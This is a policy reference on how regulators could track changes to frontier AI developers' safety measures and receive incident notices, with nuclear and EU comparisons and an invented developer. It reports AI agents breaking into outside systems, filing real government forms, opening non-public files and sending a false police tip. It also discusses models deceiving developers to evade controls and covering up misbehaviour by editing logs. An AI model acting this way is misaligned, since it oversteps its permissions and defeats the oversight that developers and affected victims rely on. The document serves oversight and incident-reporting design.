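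- the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis covers;
- the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
- the consequences of such an accident;
- the consequences of such a malfunction.

Two more cover changes that could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new kind of result. The last two concern the limits for barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from the methods of analysis in the report. The owner also needs an amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence.

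Suppose a plant owner wants to replace a backup pump with one that starts more slowly. If the change meets none of the tests and the technical specifications stay the same, the owner can install the pump without asking the NRC first. The owner must keep a written evaluation explaining why the change did not need an amendment. At least every 24 months, it must also send the NRC a brief description of each such change and a summary of the evaluation. The NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a guide for its inspectors, treats the need for a written evaluation and the need for prior approval as separate questions.

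The second rule, 10 CFR 50.71(e), keeps the baseline itself up to date. The eCFR's *Maintenance of records, making of reports* sets out the method, which suits a paper document in a ring binder:

1. The owner sends replacement pages for the parts that have changed.
2. Each new page carries a mark beside the altered text, such as a bold line in the margin, and a date or change number.
3. A list identifies which pages are now current.
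4. An authorised officer certifies either that the pages accurately present the changes since the last submission or that there were none.

The NRC explained in a 1981 letter to the industry, *Periodic Updating of Final Safety Analysis Reports (FSARs)*, that its updating rule took effect on 22 July 1980 and gave plants that already had a licence until July 1982 to bring their original reports up to date. That first revision had to be a complete report, with the old pages that still applied as well as the new ones. After that, plants had to file updates at least once a year. The current rule is looser and lets an operating plant file six months after each refuelling outage, provided that no more than 24 months pass between updates. The NRC's newer rules for reactor licensing, in the eCFR's *Updating Final Safety Analysis Reports*, also require an update at least every 24 months.

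#### What an AI regulator could copy

The officer's certificate and the change marks would suit AI reports with almost no alteration. The marks would let an official reading a long register see immediately what is new. The written evaluation is also worth copying, because it records the company's reasons at the time. If Larkfield's engineers had needed to write a paragraph before switching off the Ohio limit, they might have set a higher limit instead, or at least remembered to set one later.

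The owner of a permanently closed plant must still update its safety analysis every 24 months, since the site may hold dangerous material for years. The 2024 BIS draft would have made it too easy for a developer with a finished model to stop filing. A similar rule for AI models would prevent that.

The nuclear timetable would be too slow for AI. A nuclear update only has to include changes made up to six months before its filing date. If the next update is filed 24 months later, a change made just after the cut-off could take 30 months to appear in the safety analysis. Several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in that time.

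The other big difference is that the NRC licenses the plant, so it can refuse a change before it is made. BIS appears to have no such power, so a change report would cover a decision the company had already made. Requiring approval also has drawbacks, even in an industry that changes slowly. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC looked back at the construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant and concluded that some requests to alter the approved design "may not have been important to safety". If AI developers needed approval too, one that adjusts its safeguards weekly would file far more such requests.

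The "more than minimal increase" test is hard to transfer to AI because it depends on estimating how a change affects the frequency of an accident. Nuclear engineers can often do this for a new pump because they have decades of data on pumps, but nobody has comparable data on how often thieves steal model weights. The test also has a weakness that could carry over to AI rules. The plant's owner compares each change with a safety analysis that already includes earlier changes, so under the text of the rule alone, a series of minimal increases could add up to a large one.

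In July 2026 the NRC proposed relying more on such estimates. Power Magazine reports that reactor owners could use risk calculations, such as the frequency of core damage, to show that a change increases risk no more than minimally. They could also change some methods of analysis without asking the NRC each time, if it had approved their programme for checking their models. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for comments, and the NRC's chairman hoped that the commission would review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. An AI regulator could not do the same until developers had risk estimates that outsiders trusted.

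### The European Union's model reports

Europe has the closest existing system for AI. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, so developers can comply in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

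The code's safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. The people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. BIS's estimate for its own draft is close to that.

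A company that signs the code must give the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists the contents. Much of the list resembles a baseline report, including all safety and security measures and the type of attacker that the security is meant to stop. Two other items would be especially useful to someone tracking changes:

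- The company must justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.
- It must describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, and any new or materially updated measures that it intends to introduce for future versions.

The first item addresses the problem of the unchanged measure well. Larkfield could have written in its baseline report that its screening program was sufficient as long as the model could not guide a beginner through growing a pathogen. When a test showed that the model could, Larkfield would have to reconsider under its own condition, whether or not the program had "changed". The second item gives the regulator a list of plans to check against later reports.

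#### When a model report needs an update

The code requires an update when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Examples include a serious incident, a material change in how people use the model, and new capabilities from further training, extra tools or more computing power at the time of use. If the company deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

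A company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Each update restates the current information and includes a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. If the company checks the restatement properly, an error like Larkfield's would survive for one cycle at most. The company must give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming an update. It can take up to 15 business days longer to provide the full text, but only if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report first.

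The exceptions to the six-month rule could let a company cut security without updating its report. A company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the tools and access available to it have not changed. If Larkfield halved its security staff in February but left these unchanged, it would qualify. It would have to update the report only if it concluded that the layoffs had materially undermined its case, and none of the code's examples mentions a cut in security. The code also lets a company skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an approved reference model.

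Another part of the code might reveal the layoffs. Each company has a safety and security framework that describes how it manages risk across all its models. The company must reassess this framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, its protections have become materially less effective. The assessment must list any times the company failed to follow the framework, which would be very useful to a regulator. But the measure on notifying the AI Office covers the framework and its updates and does not mention the assessment, so an official might have to ask for it.

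An American system could adopt the changelog, the six-month plans and the stated conditions directly from the code. It should not organise reports mainly by model, as the code does. Several models may share one data centre, and a company that removes a protection there would have to update each model's report or combine the reports. A company-wide register would need only one entry listing the affected models.

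### Reconstructing a change report for 2026

No American developer had to file change reports with BIS in 2026, but two announced enough changes to reconstruct parts of such a report. The entries here are illustrative and rely only on company disclosures and press reports.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. On its policy page, Anthropic describes this version as a comprehensive rewrite built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

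If Anthropic had reported only that it had updated its policy, an official might have missed the most important change. The new documents and the old pledge need separate entries in the report. Anthropic could reasonably call the pledge "weakened" rather than "removed", since it might still pause when it had a large lead. But the pledge could then stop applying when a rival caught up, even if its wording stayed the same, so each report would have to state whether Anthropic believed it had a large lead.

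In the third quarter, both companies stopped some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It had also paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and error.

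On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on its GPT-6 Astra model that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. It also describes a hold on the largest planned training run of this kind, which OpenAI lifted on 28 August. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a broader pause in the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

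| Change | Status | What a regulator would still need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Weakened, 24 February | How does the company measure a "significant lead", and does it have one now? |
| Anthropic: roadmaps and risk reports | Added, 24 February | Which of their contents are binding, and who can alter them? |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations | Strengthened and weakened, by 31 August | Which dangerous capabilities has nobody tested since, and what would allow the tests to restart? |
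| Anthropic: pause of higher-risk training environments | Added, then removed or still in force | Which environments, on what dates, and what did the company fix before using them again? |
| OpenAI: controls on internal work with Astra | Strengthened, by 7 August | What are the controls, and how much work failed to meet them? |
| OpenAI: two-week training pause | Added and removed in August | Which models did it cover, and did other training continue? |
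| OpenAI: hold on its largest planned run | Removed, 28 August | What had changed by that date to make the run acceptable? |
| OpenAI: broader pause | Added, by 25 September | Which models count as "most capable", and which safeguards must be ready first? |

Anthropic's cyber evaluations have two statuses because halting them prevents a model from breaking out of a test on outside systems, but also takes away one way for the company to learn what the model can do. An official would want to know how long the company could go without that information.

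A report that compared only the start and end of the quarter would omit OpenAI's two-week pause in training. The pause began after 15 July and was over by 15 October, so the registers for those two dates would match. The company therefore has to list every change it made during the quarter, including those it reversed. The regulator has good reason to care about the pause, since it shows what the company considers serious enough to stop training for.

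In the field for reasons, the developer would also need to give a more definite explanation than the public has. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's broader pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked it to a separate incident on 20 September. Both accounts could be right, but they suggest different fixes.

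OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it had probably ended at least part of the broader pause by then. A report due on 15 January 2027 would have to give the date of that change and name the safeguards that replaced the pause. If those safeguards included wider monitoring of its agents, OpenAI would also have to state how much of their activity it monitored before and after the change.

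## Giving notice between quarterly reports

Larkfield, the invented developer, might discover on 16 July that someone has copied its model. Its next change report would not be due for 91 days, but the thief could be running the model that evening. BIS's 2024 draft rule had no procedure for reporting such a discovery between quarterly reports. A company could have telephoned BIS, but the rule would not have required it to.

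Most changes can wait for the quarterly report. A simple test for giving notice sooner is whether anyone outside the company would act differently in the next few weeks if they knew. If an intruder steals Larkfield's model weights, the Defense Department may want to stop relying on the model, and other developers may want to look for the same intruder. New badge readers at Larkfield can wait, because nobody outside the company has to respond to them.

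### Three kinds of discovery

An unexpected capability is something a model can do that everyone had expected it to fail at. Suppose Larkfield's testers find that a new model can write working attacks on the software that runs power stations. A theft of the model would now be much more serious, even though nobody has been harmed and no protection has failed.

In a security breach, someone gets past the protections around a model. For example, a contractor might copy the weights, or a foreign intelligence service might alter the training data.

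A model can also act outside its instructions, for example by leaving its test environment and breaking into another company's servers. No intruder is involved, and the developer may not have known that anything was wrong.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from June 2026, uses nearly the same division. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from his office, lists dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents.

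The facts a regulator needs depend on the type of event. For a capability found in testing, the regulator needs to know how the testers got the result and who can already use the model. For a breach, it needs to know what the intruder took and whether the company has shut them out. When a model has acted outside its instructions, the regulator most urgently needs to know whom the model affected and whether other copies are still doing the same work. One event can involve all three, so the form should let a company tick more than one box.

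### Deciding that a capability was unforeseen

The Future of Life Institute proposed a one-week notice for "unforeseen system behaviors", by which it meant only dual-use capabilities that a company's plans gave no reason to expect, not accidents. If an AI agent hacked a government website, notice would be required only if the hack revealed a capability that the developer had not expected, and by 2026 few developers could claim that an agent's ability to hack was unexpected. Theft of the model's weights would not require notice.

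The definition also requires the developer to compare a test result with its earlier expectations. A company that never wrote those down can decide afterwards that it expected the result. BIS's draft would not have helped, because companies would have reported which training runs they planned but not what they expected the resulting models to be able to do.

One solution, this reference's own suggestion, is for the developer to file a forecast with the report that first mentions a training run. The forecast would give the range of test results the developer expects for each dangerous capability on the regulator's list. Suppose Larkfield forecasts that its next model will complete 20% to 35% of a set of network-attack tasks. If the model completes 52%, Larkfield would have a week to notify the regulator.

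A company could get around this by forecasting a range as wide as 5% to 95%. But an official would see that range before the run began and could ask for a narrower one. After a few runs, the official could also compare the company's forecasts with its results.

A correct forecast does not make a capability less dangerous. If Larkfield had predicted 52%, the institute's definition would have allowed it to wait until the next quarterly report to disclose the result. A second trigger would fix this by also requiring notice whenever a model crossed one of the company's own risk thresholds, whether or not anyone had predicted it.

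It can be hard to tell when the week for giving notice begins. One tester may get an alarming answer that nobody else can reproduce, and repeating the work properly might take a month. The institute noted that red-team reports sometimes dismiss such results as one-offs and leave them out, even though they may reveal a real capability. The week should start with the first credible result. The company can mark the notice "unconfirmed" and withdraw it later, which makes little extra work for the regulator.

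### The deadlines and their legal force

Governments and legislators have proposed or set deadlines ranging from "immediately" to 15 days. The state deadlines in the table come from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

| Source of the deadline | Deadline | What a developer reports | Legal force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | A critical safety incident | Law in force |
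| California, SB 53 | 24 hours | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Law in force |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 72 hours | Essentially the same incidents as in California | Enacted, but takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Essentially the same incidents as in California | Enacted, but takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | None: a bill in the House |
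| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents, more broadly defined | None: a bill in Congress |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | A serious incident | Law in force |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Immediately | Incidents involving the developer's models | None evident: a demand by officials |
| Future of Life Institute | One week | An unforeseen dual-use capability | None: a recommendation from 2024 |

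California's were the only American deadlines in force during 2026, and they apply to very few events. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. Stolen weights, for example, count only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The fourth kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

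This definition matters more than the number of days. California officials said the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. By the end of November, according to Fischer and Presta, no breakout had clearly met the threshold. New York and Illinois will give developers less time but will use much the same definition, so they would probably not have received a report on those breakouts either.

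The federal bills would cover more. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, adds that developers would have to update their reports as they learned more. They could face penalties of up to $2 million per violation, and each further day without a report would count as a separate offence. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline replaced a 15-day one in an earlier proposal, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Three of that bill's four triggers require no harm, whereas most of California's do.

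The EU's AI Act is broader than California's law, but its scope is uncertain. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report it. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but only in non-binding guidance.

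### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

The Super Intelligence Force is a task force that President Trump set up in early October 2026 to advise him on AI policy ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Its demand followed a disclosure by Anthropic, described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

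The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The task force has no evident power to require this, although it sounds like an order. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that the task force is not a regulator and that no federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. According to MeriTalk, its chairman, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the visa applications two days later as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, which suggests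 that developers do not already have to report.

Even a developer that wanted to comply would have trouble, because "immediately" could be counted from the first odd log entry or from the end of the investigation. The task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. On 12 November he was still describing progress on national standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December, officials and AI companies agreed on dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* mentions no date for incident reporting.

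The task force may also give companies a reason to report incidents. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report based on Bloomberg's, says officials at the November meeting urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would report serious ones. CNA's account of the same meeting instead describes legal protection for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. Under CNA's version, a power company could safely report that an AI agent had attacked it, but the agent's developer would not be protected.

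Developers have reason to fear giving early, candid notice, because it shows what they knew and when. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor could find this information as useful as a safety engineer would. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which give limited legal protection to companies that report early. This protection should cover the act of reporting and not the incident itself, or a company could escape the consequences of its carelessness by reporting the incident.

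### Control incidents and near-misses

Any reporting process will need a definition of what to report. The best official one so far appeared on 16 October, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST is the federal standards institute, the NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the agency that helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure. Their guidance is voluntary. It defines two terms:

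- A **control incident** occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that an operator has imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight.
- A **near-miss** is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition is therefore far broader than California's. The visa applications would probably qualify, because the model left its practice environment and nobody had told it to.

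"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ, but the owner of a hacked server needs a warning either way, and it may take weeks to establish whether an adversary was involved. A rule on urgent notices should therefore require a report in both cases and let the developer determine the cause later.

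The definition does not cover an ordinary theft of weights, in which the AI system is the target and not the source, or a dangerous capability that appears only in a test. Those would need separate triggers for notice.

The word "significant" gives developers wide discretion, and the agencies left a common severity score for future work. The near-miss category could also produce far too many notices. A company with thousands of agents may block forbidden connections every hour, and some of those attempts would arguably count as near-misses. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near-misses because they reveal weak controls before anyone gets hurt. For most near-misses, a count and a short analysis in the change report would be enough. An urgent notice makes sense if only one barrier held or if the developer found the problem by luck.

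For control incidents and near-misses, the guidance asks companies to meet their legal duties first and then share information voluntarily with centres at NIST and the NSA. The NIST centre may struggle to make much use of this information. It has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### Two incidents tested against the deadlines

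On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a general public inbox.

On 18 July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that the tip went undetected for 72 days, which means Anthropic found it on about 28 September. Anthropic told the police in early October.

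The next table shows how many days after each event a notice would have been due at the latest, had each deadline applied. OpenAI's discovery date is estimated from Fischer and Presta's statement that the company waited a month to tell Australia.

| | Medicare files | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| The developer discovers the event | Day 53 (about 10 August) | Day 72 (28 September) |
| Notice due within 24 hours | Day 54 | Day 73 |
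| Notice due within 72 hours | Day 56 | Day 75 |
| Notice due within 7 days | Day 60 | Day 79 |
| Notice due within 15 days | Day 68 | Day 87 |
| What the developer did | Day 84 (10 September) | Early October, so day 75 or later |
| Quarterly filing on 15 October | Day 119 | Day 89 |

Both cases show why quarterly filing alone is not enough. A report filed on 15 October would have reached the regulator 119 days after the agent opened the Medicare files. The previous filing date, 15 July, came before OpenAI knew the agent had opened them.

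In the case of the Medicare files, OpenAI spent about 31 of the 84 days investigating before it wrote to Australia. A one-week deadline would have shortened the delay by about 24 days. The company has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

A deadline would have made almost no difference in Philadelphia, because nearly all the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. With a 15-day limit, the notice would have been due only two days before the quarterly report. Even for the Medicare files, most of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI discovered the breach. Cutting a deadline from 15 days to 24 hours saves two weeks at most, while these developers took about eight and ten weeks to notice what their models had done.

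A deadline that starts at discovery can give a company a reason not to look for incidents. CNA reports that some of the 2026 breakouts became known only after independent researchers found them. An executive at the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar that four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October, but that the true number is more than 80. His company could benefit from alarm about AI agents, and the higher figure is his own count, but he is surely right that some incidents remain unreported.

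Faster detection depends on other measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance recommends monitoring the agents, the software that runs them, the machines and the network, and placing "canaries" that raise an alarm when an agent strays. Outsiders can help too. If agents had reliably identified their developer when they contacted other systems, as GovAI's call for better attribution suggests they should, the Philadelphia police could have asked Anthropic about the tip in July. Anthropic would also have needed someone to answer, which is why the guidance asks developers to set up a channel for outside reports.

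The regulator could also require developers to search their agents' logs for unauthorised actions, and to state every quarter which agents' logs they had checked and up to what date. Agents with live internet access would need weekly or even daily checks, because Anthropic might not have found the tip any sooner if it had been required to check its July logs before an October filing.

A developer could have met every American deadline in the table without telling the victims anything. An urgent notice to BIS about the Medicare files would have gone to Washington, while the people who could fix the vulnerability were in Australia. The guidance also asks developers to notify affected parties, and a notice to the regulator should state whether the company has done so, whom it reached and how. An email to a public inbox should not count as notification until someone has answered it.

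### From the urgent notice to the next change report

The Future of Life Institute proposed that companies repeat the information from an urgent notice in the next quarterly report. This is useful because a company writes the urgent notice before it understands what happened. By the time it writes the quarterly report, it should know which protections failed, and the regulator has to correct the register of measures accordingly.

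Suppose that on 3 August a Larkfield engineer reading old logs finds something odd. The company sends this notice on 6 August (the specimen is illustrative):

> On 22 July one of our AI agents uploaded about 60 gigabytes of test data from Ohio to a public file-sharing site. Nobody had told it to. We discovered this on 3 August. The files contain no model weights. We have paused the agents doing similar work and asked the site to delete the files, but it has not replied. Measure L-01 should have limited the upload to 20 gigabytes a day, and we do not know why it failed. We will update this notice by 20 August.

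The notice is short, and it admits what Larkfield has not worked out. While investigating, the company finally learns that L-01 has been off since December. Its change report of 15 October then contains these entries:

| Measure | Entry on 15 October |
|---|---|
| L-01: limit on data leaving the Ohio servers | Correction: removed on 10 December. Our January, April and July reports were wrong. Added again on 12 August, at 40 gigabytes a day. |
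| L-06: alarm when an agent contacts an unapproved address | Added on 1 September, because of the notice of 6 August. |
| Notice of 6 August | Still open: the site deleted the files on 9 August, but we do not know whether anyone had copied them. |

The new limit is looser than the old one. Copying the 2,000-gigabyte model out of Ohio would now take at least 50 days, compared with the 100 implied in the baseline report. An official who read only the August notice would assume that Larkfield had simply fixed the problem.

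A notice should stay in every change report until the company has answered the open questions, so that nobody forgets it. The change report should also list the dates of the event, its discovery and the notice together. Larkfield took 12 days to discover the upload and three more to report it. If its next incident goes unnoticed for 40 days, the official will know that the company's monitoring may have got worse, even if the notice arrives on time.

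## Protecting and checking the reports

Larkfield's correction of 15 October contains information useful to thieves as well as to the regulator. It gives the daily limit on data leaving the Ohio servers and shows that the limit was off for eight months before the company noticed. The baseline report gives the location of every copy of the model. A regulator that collected such reports from all the leading developers for a few years would hold information that would be very useful for stealing their models, and foreign intelligence services would try to get it.

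### What the confidentiality rule covers

In the Federal Register, BIS promised to treat everything companies sent it as confidential under section 705(d) of the DPA. That section forbids publishing or disclosing the information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

Only the President can invoke the exception, and only for a defence reason. He could use it to warn military suppliers that a model they rely on is easy to steal. It is less clear that he could use it to warn hospitals that a model gives dangerous medical advice. The rule therefore protects companies from embarrassment as well as theft, and would keep secret some reports the public would want to see.

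The trade association CCIA wanted BIS to state explicitly that the reports were exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. The DPA's ban on disclosure probably exempts them already, but saying so in the rule would prevent disputes.

A ban on disclosure doesn't protect the reports from hackers. When BIS invited comments on storage, CCIA asked BIS to describe its own security protocols in the rule and to collect no more data than it needed. Among safety groups, METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made storage one of only two topics in its reply. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) also addresses storage.

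Under the draft, companies would have emailed their notifications, which was a weakness. A rival or a foreign government would like to know which training runs a company has planned, and an email leaves copies in outboxes and on mail servers. The companies' answers to BIS's questions would contain more dangerous secrets. CCIA seems to have assumed that companies would email the answers too, and asked for a safer method, but the draft left the method for submitting them to later instructions. BIS could use a secure portal for both notifications and answers, as California does for its summaries.

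Organisations that hold developers' secrets attract attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. BIS would hold secrets from many more companies than METR does.

### Splitting the file

Companies could protect themselves by leaving details out of their reports, but the details that help an official are often the same ones that would help a thief. In Larkfield's baseline report, for example, the most useful sentence to either was probably "Oregon has no limit on outgoing data."

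A better approach is to keep the details and avoid storing them all in one place. The division below is illustrative:

| Part of the file | Where it stays | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The register of measures, with status, dates and security levels, and a code for each site | BIS, on computers with no internet connection | The officials who follow that company |
| The key that matches codes to addresses | A separate system at BIS | Three named officials |
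| Known weaknesses, server settings, logs and raw test results | The developer's premises | Officials who visit |

If the register identified sites only by code, an official could still see that Site B holds the same model as Site A at a lower security level, but a thief who stole the register would not learn from it that Site B is in Oregon. The codes would protect a large company better than a small one, because a thief could guess the sites of a developer that has only two.

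For this division to work, a new rule would have to use the DPA's inspection power, which BIS left out of its 2024 draft.

Keeping documents at the company also means that staff could alter them before an inspection. To guard against this, BIS could ask for a cryptographic hash of each document on the filing date. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and in practice any later edit to the file produces a different string. BIS would store only the string, which tells a thief almost nothing about the contents. An inspector who recalculates the hash months later and gets the same result knows that the company has not altered the document since filing, although it may have been false from the start.

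Visits are slow, and officials cannot search papers held in another city. A company can also watch what an inspector reads. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one measure developers were discussing in October 2026 was to have their employees observe outside evaluators at work. That might stop leaks of trade secrets, but the company would also learn which findings had caught an evaluator's attention.

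CCIA's request to minimise data seems to conflict with a cumulative file, which grows every quarter. BIS could partly meet this request by deleting a measure's technical details, such as server settings, some time after the company replaces the measure, and keeping only its number, status and dates as a history.

#### Limits on sharing

The draft did not specify who else in the government could read the reports. BIS usually conducts its surveys for other agencies, so it presumably meant to share some of the reports' contents. IAPS wanted clear criteria for what to share and with whom. It suggested tagging groups of reports on a particular issue for specific recipients over a set period. More ambitiously, BIS could become a clearing house that processes and sorts the reports before sharing them.

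Tagging documents would be quicker than deciding separately about each one, but every agency that receives a copy is another place it could be stolen from. Often an agency needs only the answer to a question. If the Defense Department asks whether every site that holds Larkfield's model reaches RAND's security level 4, BIS can reply "no" without sending the file or naming the site that falls short.

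### Four misleading statements

Secrecy makes checking more important, because journalists, customers and rivals cannot point out mistakes in a report they never see. Suppose that Larkfield's next January report leaves BIS with these four statements:

| Statement | What is really happening |
|---|---|
| No more than 40 gigabytes a day can leave the Ohio servers. | An engineer typed 400 by mistake, and nobody has noticed. |
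| Eleven employees can copy the model weights. | Sixty can. A manager kept the old figure to avoid questions. |
| On average, the new model gives testers little help towards a biological weapon. | This is true, but a few testers got much more help than the rest. |
| We carried out one training run above the threshold. | Larkfield carried out two and is hiding one. |

A good checking system has to deal with mistakes, lies and misleading averages, and no single check would catch all four.

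### Follow-up questions and comparisons

BIS's draft allowed the agency to return incomplete answers and ask for clarification of unclear ones. But a false answer can be both complete and clear, so follow-up questions help most when they ask for something hard to invent.

If BIS asked for the settings file from the Ohio servers, for example, the file would contain the figure of 400. If it asked for the list of accounts that can copy the weights, the manager would have to hand over 60 names or forge the list. Forgery is a much bigger step than leaving an old figure in place, even at a company that could easily afford the DPA's fine, and the manager might need help from other staff. Follow-up questions probably wouldn't uncover the hidden training run, because BIS would have no reason to ask about it.

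Evidence from inside a company can also be wrong even if nobody there is lying. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as critical to security. Larkfield has about 400 agents running its model, so before relying on a server log, an official should ask which of those agents can edit it.

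Comparing a report with earlier ones requires no extra work from the company. If Larkfield has doubled its engineering staff since the baseline report but still reports eleven, an official should ask why. Comparison is good at finding contradictions, but a company can avoid them by keeping false statements consistent with its earlier reports. Comparison would also miss the wrong limit in Ohio, since Larkfield reported 40 gigabytes in October.

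To find the hidden run, BIS would need records from someone other than Larkfield. The Future of Life Institute proposed several sources:

- a registry of large clusters of advanced chips in the United States;
- reports from chip-makers on large purchases, with the identity of the buyer;
- reports from data centres on the type and number of chips they hold;
- a statement from each developer of the hardware it used for each training run.

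Suppose Larkfield reports one run of 2 × 10^26 operations on a cluster at the 2024 threshold. At 40% of full speed, the run would take about 58 days. If the data centre's records show the cluster busy for 116 days, an official can ask what it did for the other 58. Larkfield might truthfully reply that it was serving customers, so the records alone would not prove that the report is incomplete. They also can't be used to check protections, because the cluster would look equally busy whether 11 or 60 people could copy the model.

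The institute wanted stronger verification over time, including mechanisms built into chips that would show the chips' general location. These mechanisms would make a cluster harder to hide, but they too would leave most of the report unchecked.

### What an average hides

The statement about biological weapons needs a different kind of check, because it is true. The institute illustrated the problem with 100 biology experts who test whether a model helps with procuring and developing a biological weapon. On average they gain only 10% compared with other methods. But ten of the experts might gain 20%, while another ten gain nothing. If the remaining 80 each gain 10%, the average is still 10%:

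(10 × 20% + 80 × 10% + 10 × 0%) ÷ 100 = 10%

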